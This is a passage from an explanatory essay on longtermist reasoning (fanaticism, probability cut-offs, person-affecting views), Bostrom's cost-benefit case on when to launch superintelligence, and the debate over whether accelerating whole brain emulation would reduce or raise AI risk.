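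This correction matters to anyone confident that the risk will stay high, but less to someone who is unsure. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent a century and a 1 percent chance that it falls to one in a million. Humanity's expected future is then about 10,000 centuries, almost all of it from the unlikely case. Thorstad doubts that the risk will soon fall so far and stay low. But if expected value is the right guide, even a small chance of such a lasting fall can restore most of the large number.

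Thorstad's other objection is that people may not fill the space available to them. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. One projection, with an average of 1.66 births per woman, implies that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Digital minds might behave differently, since someone could program them to value expansion. Thorstad points out that people who care about creating very large populations may therefore prioritize the safety of digital minds over the wellbeing of humans.

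Another group of objections is to using expected value when probabilities are tiny. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a certain, moderate one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a gamble that will almost certainly do less good but might create trillions of blissful lives.

One defence of taking the gamble breaks it into small trades. It seems reasonable to accept a 1 percent lower chance of success in exchange for a benefit a million times greater. After about 2,750 such trades, a guaranteed benefit has become a one in a trillion chance of an unimaginably large one. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must reject at least one of the trades, or deny that a series of improvements must be an improvement overall.

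Ignoring every chance below some cut-off avoids fanaticism but lets small risks add up. A company that ignores any danger with a chance of less than one in a million could take a one in two million risk of a fatal accident two million times, which would give it about a 63 percent chance of killing someone. The company could assess its risks together, but then it would need a rule for which ones to combine. Neither supporters nor opponents of a cut-off have a satisfactory answer, and the probabilities people assign to events in other galaxies are far less reliable than those for accidents.

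On person-affecting views, people have obligations mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. Failing to create more people then harms nobody, so the large numbers don't count. Bostrom accepts in *Astronomical Waste* that, on these views, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut existing lives short by an average of perhaps 40 years. But he adds that if people alive today might live long enough to enjoy advanced technology, they have a reason to want it quickly.

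*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out this case. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years instead of 40. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it would raise life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The calculation allows any risk below about 97 percent, but if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, it would allow a risk of only 33 percent. The argument therefore depends heavily on rejuvenation. In versions where waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is often a few years.

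Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says the paper considers only existing people and leaves possible future generations for later work. Giving future generations much weight would lead to a very different answer, as it did in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*.

### Whether to hasten brain emulation

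Brain emulation also affects choices about what research to fund now. One reason to speed up emulation research is the hope that a human mind would be safer than an artificial one. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, writes that people who worry about AI have traditionally seen achieving emulation before human-level AI as desirable but unrealistic.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that trying to reach this goal would probably make things worse:

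1. Some parts of a brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will produce partial emulations long before a complete one.
2. A partial emulation that captures how the brain learns could help companies build more capable AI.
3. It might lack whatever makes people humane, so it wouldn't offer the safety of a complete emulation.
4. The research therefore does harm until it fully succeeds, and it is more likely to stall partway.

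Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data could make this problem worse. The result might work well but not think or learn as a person does, and the missing human qualities would be harder to measure and add. A project that needed so many people and methods would be difficult to keep secret until it was finished.

One commenter on the argument accepts most of it but makes an exception for mapping connectomes. The commenter says the cortex probably uses much the same learning method throughout, and scientists have already studied small pieces of it in detail, so a map of the whole brain would reveal little more about how the brain learns. It could reveal much more about the deeper areas that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion. These areas contain thousands of small groups of neurons, and researchers now characterise only about ten a year.

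In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for faster brain mapping. The cubic-millimetre maps of cortex made so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Knowing how these structures work might help developers design the reward functions that shape an AI's goals during training. Nobody has shown that a brain map can improve an AI in this way, so the benefit is as speculative as the harm.

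The two sides also disagree about strategy. The critic mainly wants to delay human-level AI. He or she doubts that research safe enough to publish could solve the hardest parts of alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The defender thinks nobody can delay AI forever, so some risk of speeding it up is acceptable if researchers learn enough about alignment from the work. A funder who shares the critic's doubts has little reason to pay for brain maps as a safety measure, though the maps might still be worth making for medicine.

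*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that a modest investment in emulation would do little good or harm. It estimates that spending $100 million before human-level AI arrives would bring that AI forward by about a day and reduce risk by about three in a million (0.3 basis points per billion dollars). Most of that reduction depends on a long halt to AI development.

If 10<sup>16</sup> lives were at stake, reducing the risk by three in a million would save an expected 30 billion. But the same number multiplies the value of every other way of reducing the risk, so it isn't a reason to fund brain emulation over the others.
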